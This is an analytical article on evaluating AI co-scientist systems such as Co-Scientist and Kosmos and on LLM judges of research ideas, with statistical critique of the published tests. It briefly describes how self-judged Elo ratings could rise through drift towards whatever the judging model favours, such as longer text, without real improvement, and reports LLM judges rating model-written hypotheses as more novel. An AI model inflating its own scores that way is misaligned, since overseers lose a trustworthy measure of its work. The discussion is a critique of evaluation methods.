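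To support the score, Mitchener and colleagues report that laboratory data confirmed the predicted protein binding 3.3 times as often in the top-scoring group as in the bottom one. But some difference was guaranteed, because the score already includes a point for that kind of confirmation.

In *When AI Does Science*, outside researchers Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by comparing the genes it had picked with random ones. The results were mixed. One hypothesis held up well. The activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted how strongly breast cancer cells switched on a group of other genes after radiation, and only 0.39 per cent of random genes did so equally well. Another hypothesis, based on four types of cell, failed because 76 per cent of random gene sets showed at least as strong a relationship.

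The third result was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. Its link with recurrence was statistically significant in a standard test (p = 0.007), and it ranked patients by risk better than about 98 per cent of random 12-gene sets. Yet 37 per cent of random sets showed at least as large an effect on risk, probably because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing. The p-value alone would have made these 12 genes look far more unusual than they were.

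AutoDiscovery, a system built by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, has the same fault as Kosmos. Ai2 found that the system produced hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts supplied the context.

Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. Experts have to check the claims, and a typical Kosmos report gives them 75 to 100. The developers hope that further training will bring Kosmos's "scientific taste" closer to that of experts. They have also let scientists back into the process. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that discusses the approach with its users and responds to feedback while it works, so a scientist who notices it analysing something trivial can redirect it before it writes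 a report.

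## What the tests of Co-Scientist's ranking measured

The hypothesis at the top of a ranking may be the one most likely to be true, the most novel, the one specialists like best, or the one that works in the laboratory. A system could rank well by one standard and badly by the others. Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist, running on Gemini 2.0 models, against all four. Google has since released stronger models, so the scores are for the system as it was in early 2025.

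### Correct answers and good hypotheses

The simplest test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with known answers in biology, physics and chemistry. Co-Scientist produced answers to each question and rated them in its tournament. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 per cent of the questions, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

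The link between rating and accuracy is evidence that the judge can often recognise a correct answer. The 78.4 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about the ranking, because it also depends on how many of the answers were correct. If 75 per cent of all the answers were correct, picking one at random would be right almost as often as picking the top-rated one.

Exam answers are also easier to judge than research hypotheses, since a model can often work out the answer from what it learned in training. In a test closer to research, the developers took good and bad hypotheses from recent papers and checked whether Co-Scientist's review scores separated them. They measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good hypothesis scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer has an AUC of 1, and random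 guessing gives 0.5.

The review scores had an AUC of 0.521. Adding the Meta-review agent's feedback raised it to 0.597.

To see roughly what these figures would mean for a shortlist, suppose that half the hypotheses on a long list are good, that the scores of good and bad hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, and that a scientist reads the top-scoring sixth. If she chose at random instead, half of what she read would be good. An AUC of 0.521 raises that share to about 53 per cent, which is hardly worth having, and an AUC of 0.597 raises it to about 63 per cent, a modest but useful gain.

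The tournament may do better than the review scores because it compares hypotheses in pairs, whereas tied scores pull the AUC towards 0.5. But the system also uses reviews to discard some hypotheses before any match. If that filter is only slightly better than chance, it will discard good hypotheses at almost the same rate as bad ones.

Gottweis and colleagues also found that simulated debate ranked hypotheses substantially better than a simple comparison prompt and reduced the bias towards whichever hypothesis was presented second. Co-Scientist uses debates only for matches between top-ranked hypotheses, so the less reliable simple prompt still determines which hypotheses reach those matches.

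### Recognising old ideas

The novelty test had a clearer result. The developers had the system score ideas that other researchers had already published, so a good reviewer should have given them low marks. The ideas averaged 6.14 out of 10 for novelty when the system did not search the literature, and 2.38 when it did.

Co-Scientist's initial review, which doesn't search the literature, therefore probably passes many ideas that aren't new. The full review can still reject those, so passing them does less harm than permanently discarding a new idea.

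A reviewer that gave every idea a 2 would also do well on this test, so the test has to be paired with one that uses new ideas. Those are harder to collect, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that an idea is new.

### Why rising ratings are not enough

The developers' main evidence that Co-Scientist improves its hypotheses over time is a rise in the hypotheses' Elo ratings. For each of 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, they divided the hypotheses into ten groups, from the earliest to the latest, and recorded the highest rating and the average of the ten highest in each group. Averaged across the goals, both measures rose over time. In a subset of 15 goals, the developers saw no sign of the ratings levelling off, and they suggest that more computing could bring further improvement.

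The rise shows that the judge preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones, but not why. Suppose the judge favors longer text, and each revision adds a paragraph of background without changing the idea. If the judge picks the longer version 64% of the time, each revision's rating will settle about 100 points above the previous one's. After four revisions, the rating will have risen by about 400 points without any improvement in the hypothesis, and it would keep rising as long as the system found more to add.

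Co-Scientist's design makes this kind of drift hard to rule out, because Gemini 2.0 models wrote the hypotheses, criticised them and chose the winners. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system does not directly optimise the Elo rating. But the Evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses and the Meta-review agent passes on recurring criticisms, so later hypotheses will tend to resemble those the judging model rates highly. Ratings from that model could therefore rise even if the hypotheses were no better, and it would take a different judge to find out whether the hypotheses had improved.

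The same doubt applies to the developers' finding that the Evolution agent's revisions made hypotheses substantially better, at least where a language model did the scoring.

For the tests on the 15 goals, seven biomedical experts set problems in their own fields and supplied their best guesses at a solution. These guesses were entered in a tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and answers from five other language models. Co-Scientist eventually rated higher than the experts and the other models, although two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, were competitive while using far less computing. The outside entries give the ratings a fixed point of comparison, but Co-Scientist still did the judging. A hypothesis that several agents have revised may also read more like a finished proposal than a busy researcher's best guess does.

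Co-Scientist also revised the experts' guesses. The ratings of the revised guesses at first rose much like those of the system's own hypotheses and later overtook them. If the ratings are right, the experts' ideas were better starting points than the system's. The developers call the finding preliminary. Asking the experts whether they prefer the revised versions would be an obvious way to check it.

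### What the experts preferred

For 11 of the 15 problems, the experts who had set them compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other models, without knowing which was which. They ranked the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4 and rated each for novelty and impact on a five-point scale. To rate highly for impact, a hypothesis had to address an important open question and have the potential to advance understanding substantially or lead to practical applications. These criteria cover both of Kitcher's kinds of significance, so the experts were rating how much the hypotheses mattered as well as how sound they seemed.

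Co-Scientist did best on all three measures, with an average rank of 2.36, a novelty rating of 3.64 and an impact rating of 3.09. But the average rank expected by chance is 2.5. Over the 11 problems, Co-Scientist's ranks added up to 26, against 27.5 expected by chance. Placing it two ranks lower on a single problem would have removed that advantage. If all four models were equally good, each would have about a 39 per cent chance of ranking at least this well.

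The published chart makes the results look more precise than they are. Its error bars show probable errors, so they should contain the true value only half the time. They are about a third as wide as the 95 per cent intervals in the developers' other charts. Gottweis and colleagues do describe the evaluation as small and the ratings as subjective. The average impact rating of 3.09 is near the middle of the scale, so on average the experts thought the hypotheses moderately important.

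The experts' preferences appeared to agree with the automated evaluation about the order of a few systems. That order could be right even if the hypotheses within each system's list were poorly ordered. A scientist using Co-Scientist needs to know whether its first hypothesis is better than its fiftieth, and comparing Co-Scientist with OpenAI's o1 doesn't show that.

Another exercise covered drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. Nine oncologists rated 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals, but a clinician had already removed the weak ones. Suppose a system writes 100 proposals, 60 of them sound, and a clinician removes 30 of the 40 weak ones. The oncologists will find that 60 of the 70 proposals they read, or 86 per cent, are sound. Screening proposals first is a sensible way to save specialists' time, but it removes the proposals that would best show whether the system rates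 bad ideas highly.

### Leukaemia drugs in the laboratory

How well a proposal is written doesn't affect whether a drug works on cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might stop the growth of acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-moving cancer of the blood and bone marrow. Experts chose 5 of 30 candidates for testing, and 3 of the 5 inhibited AML cells. Earlier laboratory research already supported some of the candidates, such as binimetinib and pacritinib.

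The team also tested three candidates meant to be entirely new for AML, and only one, KIRA6, worked. Further tests on cells supported some of the drug combinations the system had proposed.

Three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and one out of three is compatible with almost any rate, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A real difference would be unsurprising, since drugs with earlier evidence behind them should succeed more often.

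Testing more of the experts' favourites would narrow the ranges but, as with Robin's drugs, would not show whether the ranking had helped. If most of the system's proposals inhibit AML cells, whatever their rank, the favourites would probably do well even if the ratings were noise. The experts may also have picked the best candidates from a badly ordered list.

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) discusses the overreading of results like these. Li argues that, for systems such as Co-Scientist and Robin, selected laboratory tests justify calling a candidate "supported under the reported search and assay conditions", but not calling it a clinically validated therapy. Li calls sliding from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift". Going from "three of the five drugs worked" to "the ranking works" would be a similar drift.

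### Liver fibrosis and a human comparison

A study of liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver, provides a small comparison between Co-Scientist's choices and a person's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system how the disease is driven in part by epigenomic changes, which are chemical and structural changes that affect how active a gene is without altering its DNA sequence. The team used one carefully written prompt and one response, according to Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. The prompt specified the area of research and the laboratory method.

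Co-Scientist proposed three drug targets. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford professor and co-author of the study, selected two more from the literature. The team grew tiny liver-like organs from stem cells and exposed them to a protein that triggers scarring, adding each drug at the same time. A fluorescent label tracked the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, and a stain for cell nuclei showed whether the drug was toxic.

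| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Reduced scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Three inhibitors | All three reduced scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | One inhibitor | No reduction, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | One inhibitor | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | One inhibitor | No reduction |

Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, did especially well. It prevented 91 per cent of the changes that the scarring protein causes in the packaging of the cells' DNA, and it promoted the growth of healthy liver cells.

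Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of the other two did, which favours Co-Scientist, but not by much. If exactly two of the five targets work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both in the group of three 30 per cent of the time. The three BRD4 drugs add little, because they all act on the same target.

Peltz's choices may also be a poor guide to what experts would do. According to Dolan, he chose his two targets because they had more published support, such as evidence that EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. A specialist looking for the best new treatment might avoid targets that others had already studied. A panel of specialists, each free to choose by any standard, would be a stronger comparison.

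The drugs were added at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether they prevent scars. Patients usually have scars by the time they need treatment. Peltz told Dolan that his team was collecting more data on whether vorinostat also reduces established fibrosis.

ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post written before the study came out, repeats a critic's complaint that Co-Scientist's drugs were not novel because people had already studied them for liver fibrosis. Peltz's own search found over 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat and only two tested it directly against the disease. Those two studies show that the idea was not new, but they are few enough that many liver specialists could have overlooked it. Bringing a neglected drug to their attention is useful even if someone else thought of it first.

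Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes another liver project, in which Filippo Menolascina's team at the University of Edinburgh uses Co-Scientist to look for overlooked links in the literature. PulseAugur's summary of the announcement, *Google DeepMind's AI aids liver disease research, identifies new drug targets*, adds that experiments later supported a hypothesis about the NLRP3 inflammasome, a group of proteins involved in inflammation. This is another success for one of the system's hypotheses, but estimating a success rate would also require knowing how many others the team tested and how those turned out.

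### The bacterial mystery

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI can build its own capsid, a protein shell that carries its DNA, but not the tail needed to inject that DNA into a cell. Most phages infect only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found that this happens because the capsids take tails from phages that infect different species, and each kind of tail lets them enter a different kind of bacterium.

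Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team needed a question they had already explored themselves to test the system. The question they put to Co-Scientist was a good choice because they had not yet published their experimental answer, and they could check the system's answer without years of further experiments.

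Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had found. Costa told the BBC that it was "a mirror" of results that had taken several years to reach (quoted in Horizons, *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, 2025). Dolan reports that other leading models failed to produce the same hypothesis.

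Of the laboratory cases, this one comes closest to testing the order of the list. The team examined the five highest-ranked hypotheses, and the one that matched their result was first. A random order would have put it first one time in five, so this is mild evidence for the ranking. Three such successes in three lists would be much stronger evidence, since a random order would produce them less than 1 per cent of the time. Some of the lower-ranked hypotheses also led to new lines of research in the team's laboratories, which a scientist who read only the first hypothesis would have missed.

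ArnoldIT, citing *New Scientist*, objects that Co-Scientist had access to a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team proposed a version of the same hypothesis. In that paper, the team reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, but they thought at the time that this happened only with phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that capsids can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which helps explain how cf-PICIs reach other species.

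Penadés replied that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the pieces together. This seems fair, and it makes the achievement smaller but still real. Once someone asks how tail-stealing elements reach many species, it is fairly easy to suggest that they steal many kinds of tail. The researchers were slow to suggest this, perhaps because they believed the tails had to come from the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked that supposed restriction. The restriction was wrong, but a system that overlooks correct ones will produce bad hypotheses.

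Comparing Co-Scientist's days with the Imperial team's years is also misleading. The team had thought about the question for over a decade, but their work included the experiments that established the answer. Co-Scientist supplied only the hypothesis, which would still have needed testing. Even so, according to ArnoldIT, the team said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years.

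The test provides little evidence of whether Co-Scientist can judge significance, because Penadés and his colleagues had already decided the question was worth years of work, and every hypothesis on the list was an answer to it.

### How to test the order

None of these laboratory studies reports results for hypotheses from the bottom of Co-Scientist's ranking, so a top-ranked hypothesis may have succeeded because the ranking was good, because the whole pool of hypotheses was good, or because the experts chose well.

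A trial with leukaemia drugs could separate these explanations, because the same cell test works for every candidate. It might run as follows:

1. Before starting, the researchers fix the goal, the cell test, the doses and what will count as success. They run Co-Scientist once and save the full ranking, along with the hypotheses it discarded.
2. They select equal numbers of drugs at random from the top and bottom thirds of the ranking, and some from the discarded hypotheses.
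3. Specialists who haven't seen the ratings choose an equally large group from the whole list, which they read in random order.
4. The laboratory tests every selected drug without knowing which group it came from.

If the top group does better than the bottom group, the ranking contains information about which drugs work. Comparing the top group with the specialists' choices shows whether the ranking picks drugs as well as the specialists do. Testing the discarded hypotheses shows how many good ideas the filters lose. The researchers could also rank the drugs by a simple rule, such as the number of papers that mention each one together with leukaemia. If that ranking did equally well, the tournament would use much more computation than counting papers for no better result.

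A trial comparing drugs from the top and bottom of the ranking would need much larger groups than the published tests used. Suppose a laboratory tested five drugs from each end, and three from the top worked but only one from the bottom. If the ranking had no bearing on whether drugs worked, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about 26 per cent of the time. The trial would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A laboratory that screens drugs on cells could easily test that many, but the system usually presents only ten candidates.

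This would establish whether the ranking predicts which drugs work. To find out whether it predicts which drugs are worth testing, the researchers would also need to know how much a positive result for each drug would matter. A panel of doctors, scientists and patients could score this before anyone saw the ratings. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Group | Success rate | Average value of a success | Average value per test |
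|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Bottom third | 30% | 30 | 9 |

In this example, the top third contains mostly low-risk candidates, such as close relatives of existing leukaemia drugs, and the bottom third contains treatments that would help patients who have none. The ranking correctly places the drugs that are more likely to work higher, but if every test costs the same, the laboratory would do better to test the bottom third first. The panel could also assign a value to negative results, which might widen or close the gap between the two thirds.

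A trial like this suits questions that a laboratory can answer in days. Testing hypotheses about unknown mechanisms could take years per experiment, so it would be more practical to copy the bacterial test. Many laboratories have unpublished results. Researchers could collect a few dozen, ask Co-Scientist the questions they answer, and record where the correct answer appeared on each list, or that it was missing.

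## Do language models agree with experts about which ideas matter?

Developers often check an LLM judge by asking whether experts would have made the same choices. This can be the only practical check when research may take decades to produce results. But experts can share a mistake, and they disagree with one another, so even an excellent judge can't match all of them.

### Blind reviews in 2024

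In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran an early large comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model. Over 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas and reviewed others without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible.

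Si, Yang and Hashimoto warned that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed having researchers carry out the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that after researchers did so, human ideas scored higher than LLM ideas on many measures. An expert's rating of an untested idea is partly a forecast, and an LLM judge that reproduces the rating will also reproduce the expert's errors.

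### How much agreement is possible?

Conference reviews give a rough idea of how much experts disagree. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences to measure how often two independent reviewers preferred the same paper out of a pair. The reviewers agreed 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

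Now imagine a perfect judge who knows how all the experts in a field would vote on every pair, and always picks the majority's favourite. If a share q of the experts favours that idea, the judge matches a randomly chosen expert with probability q, and two randomly chosen experts match each other with probability q² + (1 − q)². Very different patterns of opinion can produce the same 61 per cent:

| Pattern of opinion | Two experts agree | Perfect judge agrees with one expert |
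|---|---|---|
| Experts split 73 to 27 on every pair | 61% | 73% |
| Experts are unanimous on 22% of pairs and evenly split on the rest | 61% | 61% |

For any other pattern with 61 per cent agreement, a perfect judge would score somewhere between these two figures. A judge could score higher only by learning the personal tastes of whoever supplied the answers. A score of 70 per cent might therefore be close to the best possible, and a judge that agrees with experts more often than they agree with one another may only have learned the majority view.

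Asking more experts helps in the first case. If five of them voted on each pair, the perfect judge would match their majority about 88 per cent of the time. Extra votes don't help in the second case, because the field has no majority view on most pairs.

### What scientists thought of models' hypotheses

In their main study, Bao and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to answer questions about ideas in their own line of work. A language model extracted the puzzle, background facts and hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers then gave 26 language models the puzzle and background, but not the original hypotheses, and asked them to propose new ones.

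Each author then received five of the models' hypotheses and rated how novel, feasible, and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to pursue it. A total of 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Nobody in the study rated significance itself, and the closest measure, willingness to pursue a hypothesis, also depends on a scientist's money, equipment and plans. Every hypothesis addressed a puzzle that the rater had already considered worth a paper, so the study mostly measured agreement about the answers rather than about which puzzles matter.

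Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web) rated hypotheses using the same instructions and scales. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

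When LLM judges chose between two hypotheses, they agreed with the scientists 53 to 61 per cent of the time. This supports the use of pairwise comparisons in Co-Scientist and Robin. But the judges' preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning, so any such ranking depends partly on how the question is phrased.

The LLM judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 scored them 7.30 to 6.20, and Gemini scored them 6.67 to 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the scientists' ratings, but the scientists had rated only the models' hypotheses. The preference isn't necessarily an error, because the blind reviewers in the 2024 study also found a model's ideas more novel. Its size is doubtful, since one judge's gap was about twice the other's.

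### What the scientists preferred

The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled the ones in their own papers. They rated these as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true, which made them more willing to pursue them. With the other ratings held fixed, the rated probability that a hypothesis was true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses in general, but didn't rate them lower. All the participants knew that a language model had written what they were reading, so some of this reluctance may be a reaction to the source.

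It can be sensible for one scientist to prefer familiar ideas, because they already have the equipment and may well have been right the first time. The same preference is riskier for a whole field, as Kitcher's example of the chemists showed. An LLM judge trained to share individual scientists' preferences would agree with them more often, but could also push them all towards the dependable method.

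The models hardly ever propose null hypotheses, which predict no effect where one might expect it. Only 0.8 per cent of the papers had one, and every model, including systems that could search the web, proposed them far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from the literature, since journals publish few negative results. They also examined abstracts from about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share with no null statement had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though the researchers can't say that language models caused the change. The gap in the models' proposals matters for a co-scientist system because its tournament can only rank hypotheses that an agent has written.

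### Training a judge on the ratings

Bao and colleagues next used the Bradley–Terry model to train a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the scientist. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the strongest of three general-purpose models that other developers had trained on human preferences.

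| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B trained on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The results below 50 per cent in the last row probably come from ties, since LLM judges often gave both hypotheses nearly the same mark. The trained models beat the strongest existing ones by up to 27 per cent, and by 14 percentage points on average. So the scientists' ratings contain a pattern that a model can learn, and randomness in those ratings can't fully explain the untrained judges' weak results.

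The trained models also exceeded the 61 per cent agreement between conference reviewers, which Bao and colleagues treat as a realistic human reference. But the reviewers had judged finished papers by other people, whereas the scientists rated short hypotheses about their own puzzles. Nobody measured how often a second scientist would have agreed with those ratings, so the true ceiling could be barely above 69 per cent or well above it.

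Models trained on novelty alone matched the scientists' judgments of feasibility only 41 to 49 per cent of the time, which suggests that novelty and feasibility tend to conflict. A laboratory using such a model would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other, and would need another way to assess importance. Bao and colleagues add that the model has learned current taste. Criteria change as a field advances, so the model would need new ratings to keep up.

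### Whole proposals about AI safety

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested overall judgments instead of separate qualities. Their benchmark consists of pairs of research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this work concerns future systems, so there is often no result against which to check a proposal's value. The benchmark uses experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers, which Baig and colleagues produced in four steps:

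1. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each one. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes each.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
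4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They allowed each proposal into at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

The correct answer for each pair is one researcher's preference, and a single person supplied 38 of the 92 answers. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the answers with scores from researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Their estimate was 77 per cent, but it could have been anywhere from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs the ten-pair limit removed.

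This figure is for fairly clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time. If the people who supplied the answers were no more reliable than their colleagues, then by the earlier reasoning a perfect judge would score between 77 and 87 per cent on the final pairs.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, somebody didn't know of relevant earlier work. More reading time might remove those disagreements. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Experiments might eventually settle these. In 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease of completion differently, so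 they could agree on all the facts and still choose different projects, like the hospital and the institute with their leukaemia hypotheses.

Fable 5 did best of the 19 language models tested, picking the researcher's preferred proposal in 60 per cent of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. Newer models did not reliably do better. Baig and colleagues report 51 per cent for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 56 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025.

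### What 92 pairs can establish

Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Fable 5's result is at the top of that range and is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to 69 per cent. It was also the best result among 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would have scored 60 per cent or more about half the time.

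There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it did more reasoning, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a version of the test where it scored proposals one at a time. Both versions use the same pairs, so the two results are not independent evidence.

The pairs aren't independent either, because the 92 are built from only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. Removing the pairs that include those four leaves 52, on which Fable 5 scored 62 per cent and people about 70, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A test would need roughly 200 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a judge with 60 per cent accuracy from random guessing. Scores somewhat below 50 per cent therefore need the same caution as scores somewhat above it. The benchmark is good evidence that the typical model does much worse than people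 on these proposals, but it can't reliably show which model is best.

### Importance and novelty

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair would matter more for making advanced AI systems safer, a direct question about significance. They asked separately about novelty. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with the model's own overall choices and with the researchers' overall choices.

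| Model | Importance, own choices | Importance, researchers' choices | Novelty, own choices | Novelty, researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The models chose the proposals they judged important, but their judgments of importance did little to predict the researchers' choices. Their judgments of novelty predicted those choices better, yet had almost no influence on the models' own choices. The models' poor performance therefore comes partly from how they combined these judgments.

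The researchers never scored importance separately, so they may have disagreed with the models about which proposals were important, or they may have agreed but cared more about novelty. The pattern may also be largely due to one person, who supplied 38 of the answers. Separate importance scores from ten other researchers could help tell these explanations apart.

The models had another weakness that bears directly on co-scientist systems. They often judged proposals on how well they answered the research question, although the instructions told both people and models to judge them on their merits instead. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five models rose by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. With the questions visible, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs from different questions and 31 per cent on pairs from the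 same question.

Co-Scientist's matches are all of the second kind because every hypothesis in a tournament addresses the same goal. Fit with the goal is a legitimate criterion there, and 18 pairs is a very small sample. But a judge that gives too much weight to directness could rank a trivial hypothesis above an important one that addresses the goal less directly.

### Poor judges or a poor standard?

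Low agreement could mean that the models judge badly or that the experts' ratings are an unreliable standard. The ratings have obvious faults. Six minutes is a short time to assess a four-month project, and one reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that the experts had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues describe a small trial that also shows how far experts can differ. In December 2025 they chose the two proposals they thought best from 40 model-written ones and entered them, unlabelled, in a real selection round for research projects. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

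Unreliable answers don't seem to be the main problem, because the models also missed many preferences that the researchers shared. Fable 5 scored 64 per cent on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the answer and 56 per cent on the 16 where most opposed it. Kimi K3 scored 57 and 56 per cent. The groups are small, but these gaps should be much larger if unreliable answers were the main problem.

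Some of the errors can be detected without experts. Reversing the order of two proposals noticeably changed the average model's stated preference, and shifted some models' preferences by about 25 percentage points, although the order has no bearing on which proposal matters more. Fable 5, the best judge, shifted by only about 4 points, no more than when it answered the same question twice, so this criticism applies much less to it.

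Language models can do well at other parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts a set of eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The experts competed with the models and did not supply the answers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the test does not measure this because the problems are fixed in advance.

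*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Research communities also show their preferences through the work they do, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses that work as its standard. The study gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method avoids hurried ratings, but it would count a proposal better than anything the field attempted as a miss.

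How well each of the two explanations applies depends on the quality being judged. If a specialist says that an assay won't work, or that somebody has already tried it, a model that disagrees is probably wrong and should learn from the specialist. Expertise gives less authority on importance, which is why Kitcher's well-ordered science leaves the weighting to representatives of the whole society. A model that matched ten safety researchers on every pair would have learned how those ten people weigh importance against novelty, and another ten might weigh them differently.

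## Can language models predict which ideas will succeed?

Researchers can test a judge's choice against later events, without relying on anyone's opinion of the untested idea. They can run the experiment to see whether the idea works, wait to see whether the field takes it up, or count how often later papers cite it. These outcomes can differ. A drug might kill leukaemia cells in a dish even if no other laboratory pursues it, and a fashionable approach can gather thousands of citations before it fails. Nearly all the studies concern research on AI itself, where an experiment is usually a program and most papers are free to read.

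### How ratings changed after the experiments

The 2024 rating study did not test whether the ideas would work. Si and colleagues therefore had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the experts' ideas and 24 of the model's, all new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of those topics, so nobody could choose the more promising ideas. They could change the datasets and comparisons but not the method, and they spent about 100 hours each. Fifty-eight reviewers then judged the resulting papers and code without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed each idea.

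| Average score out of 10 | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

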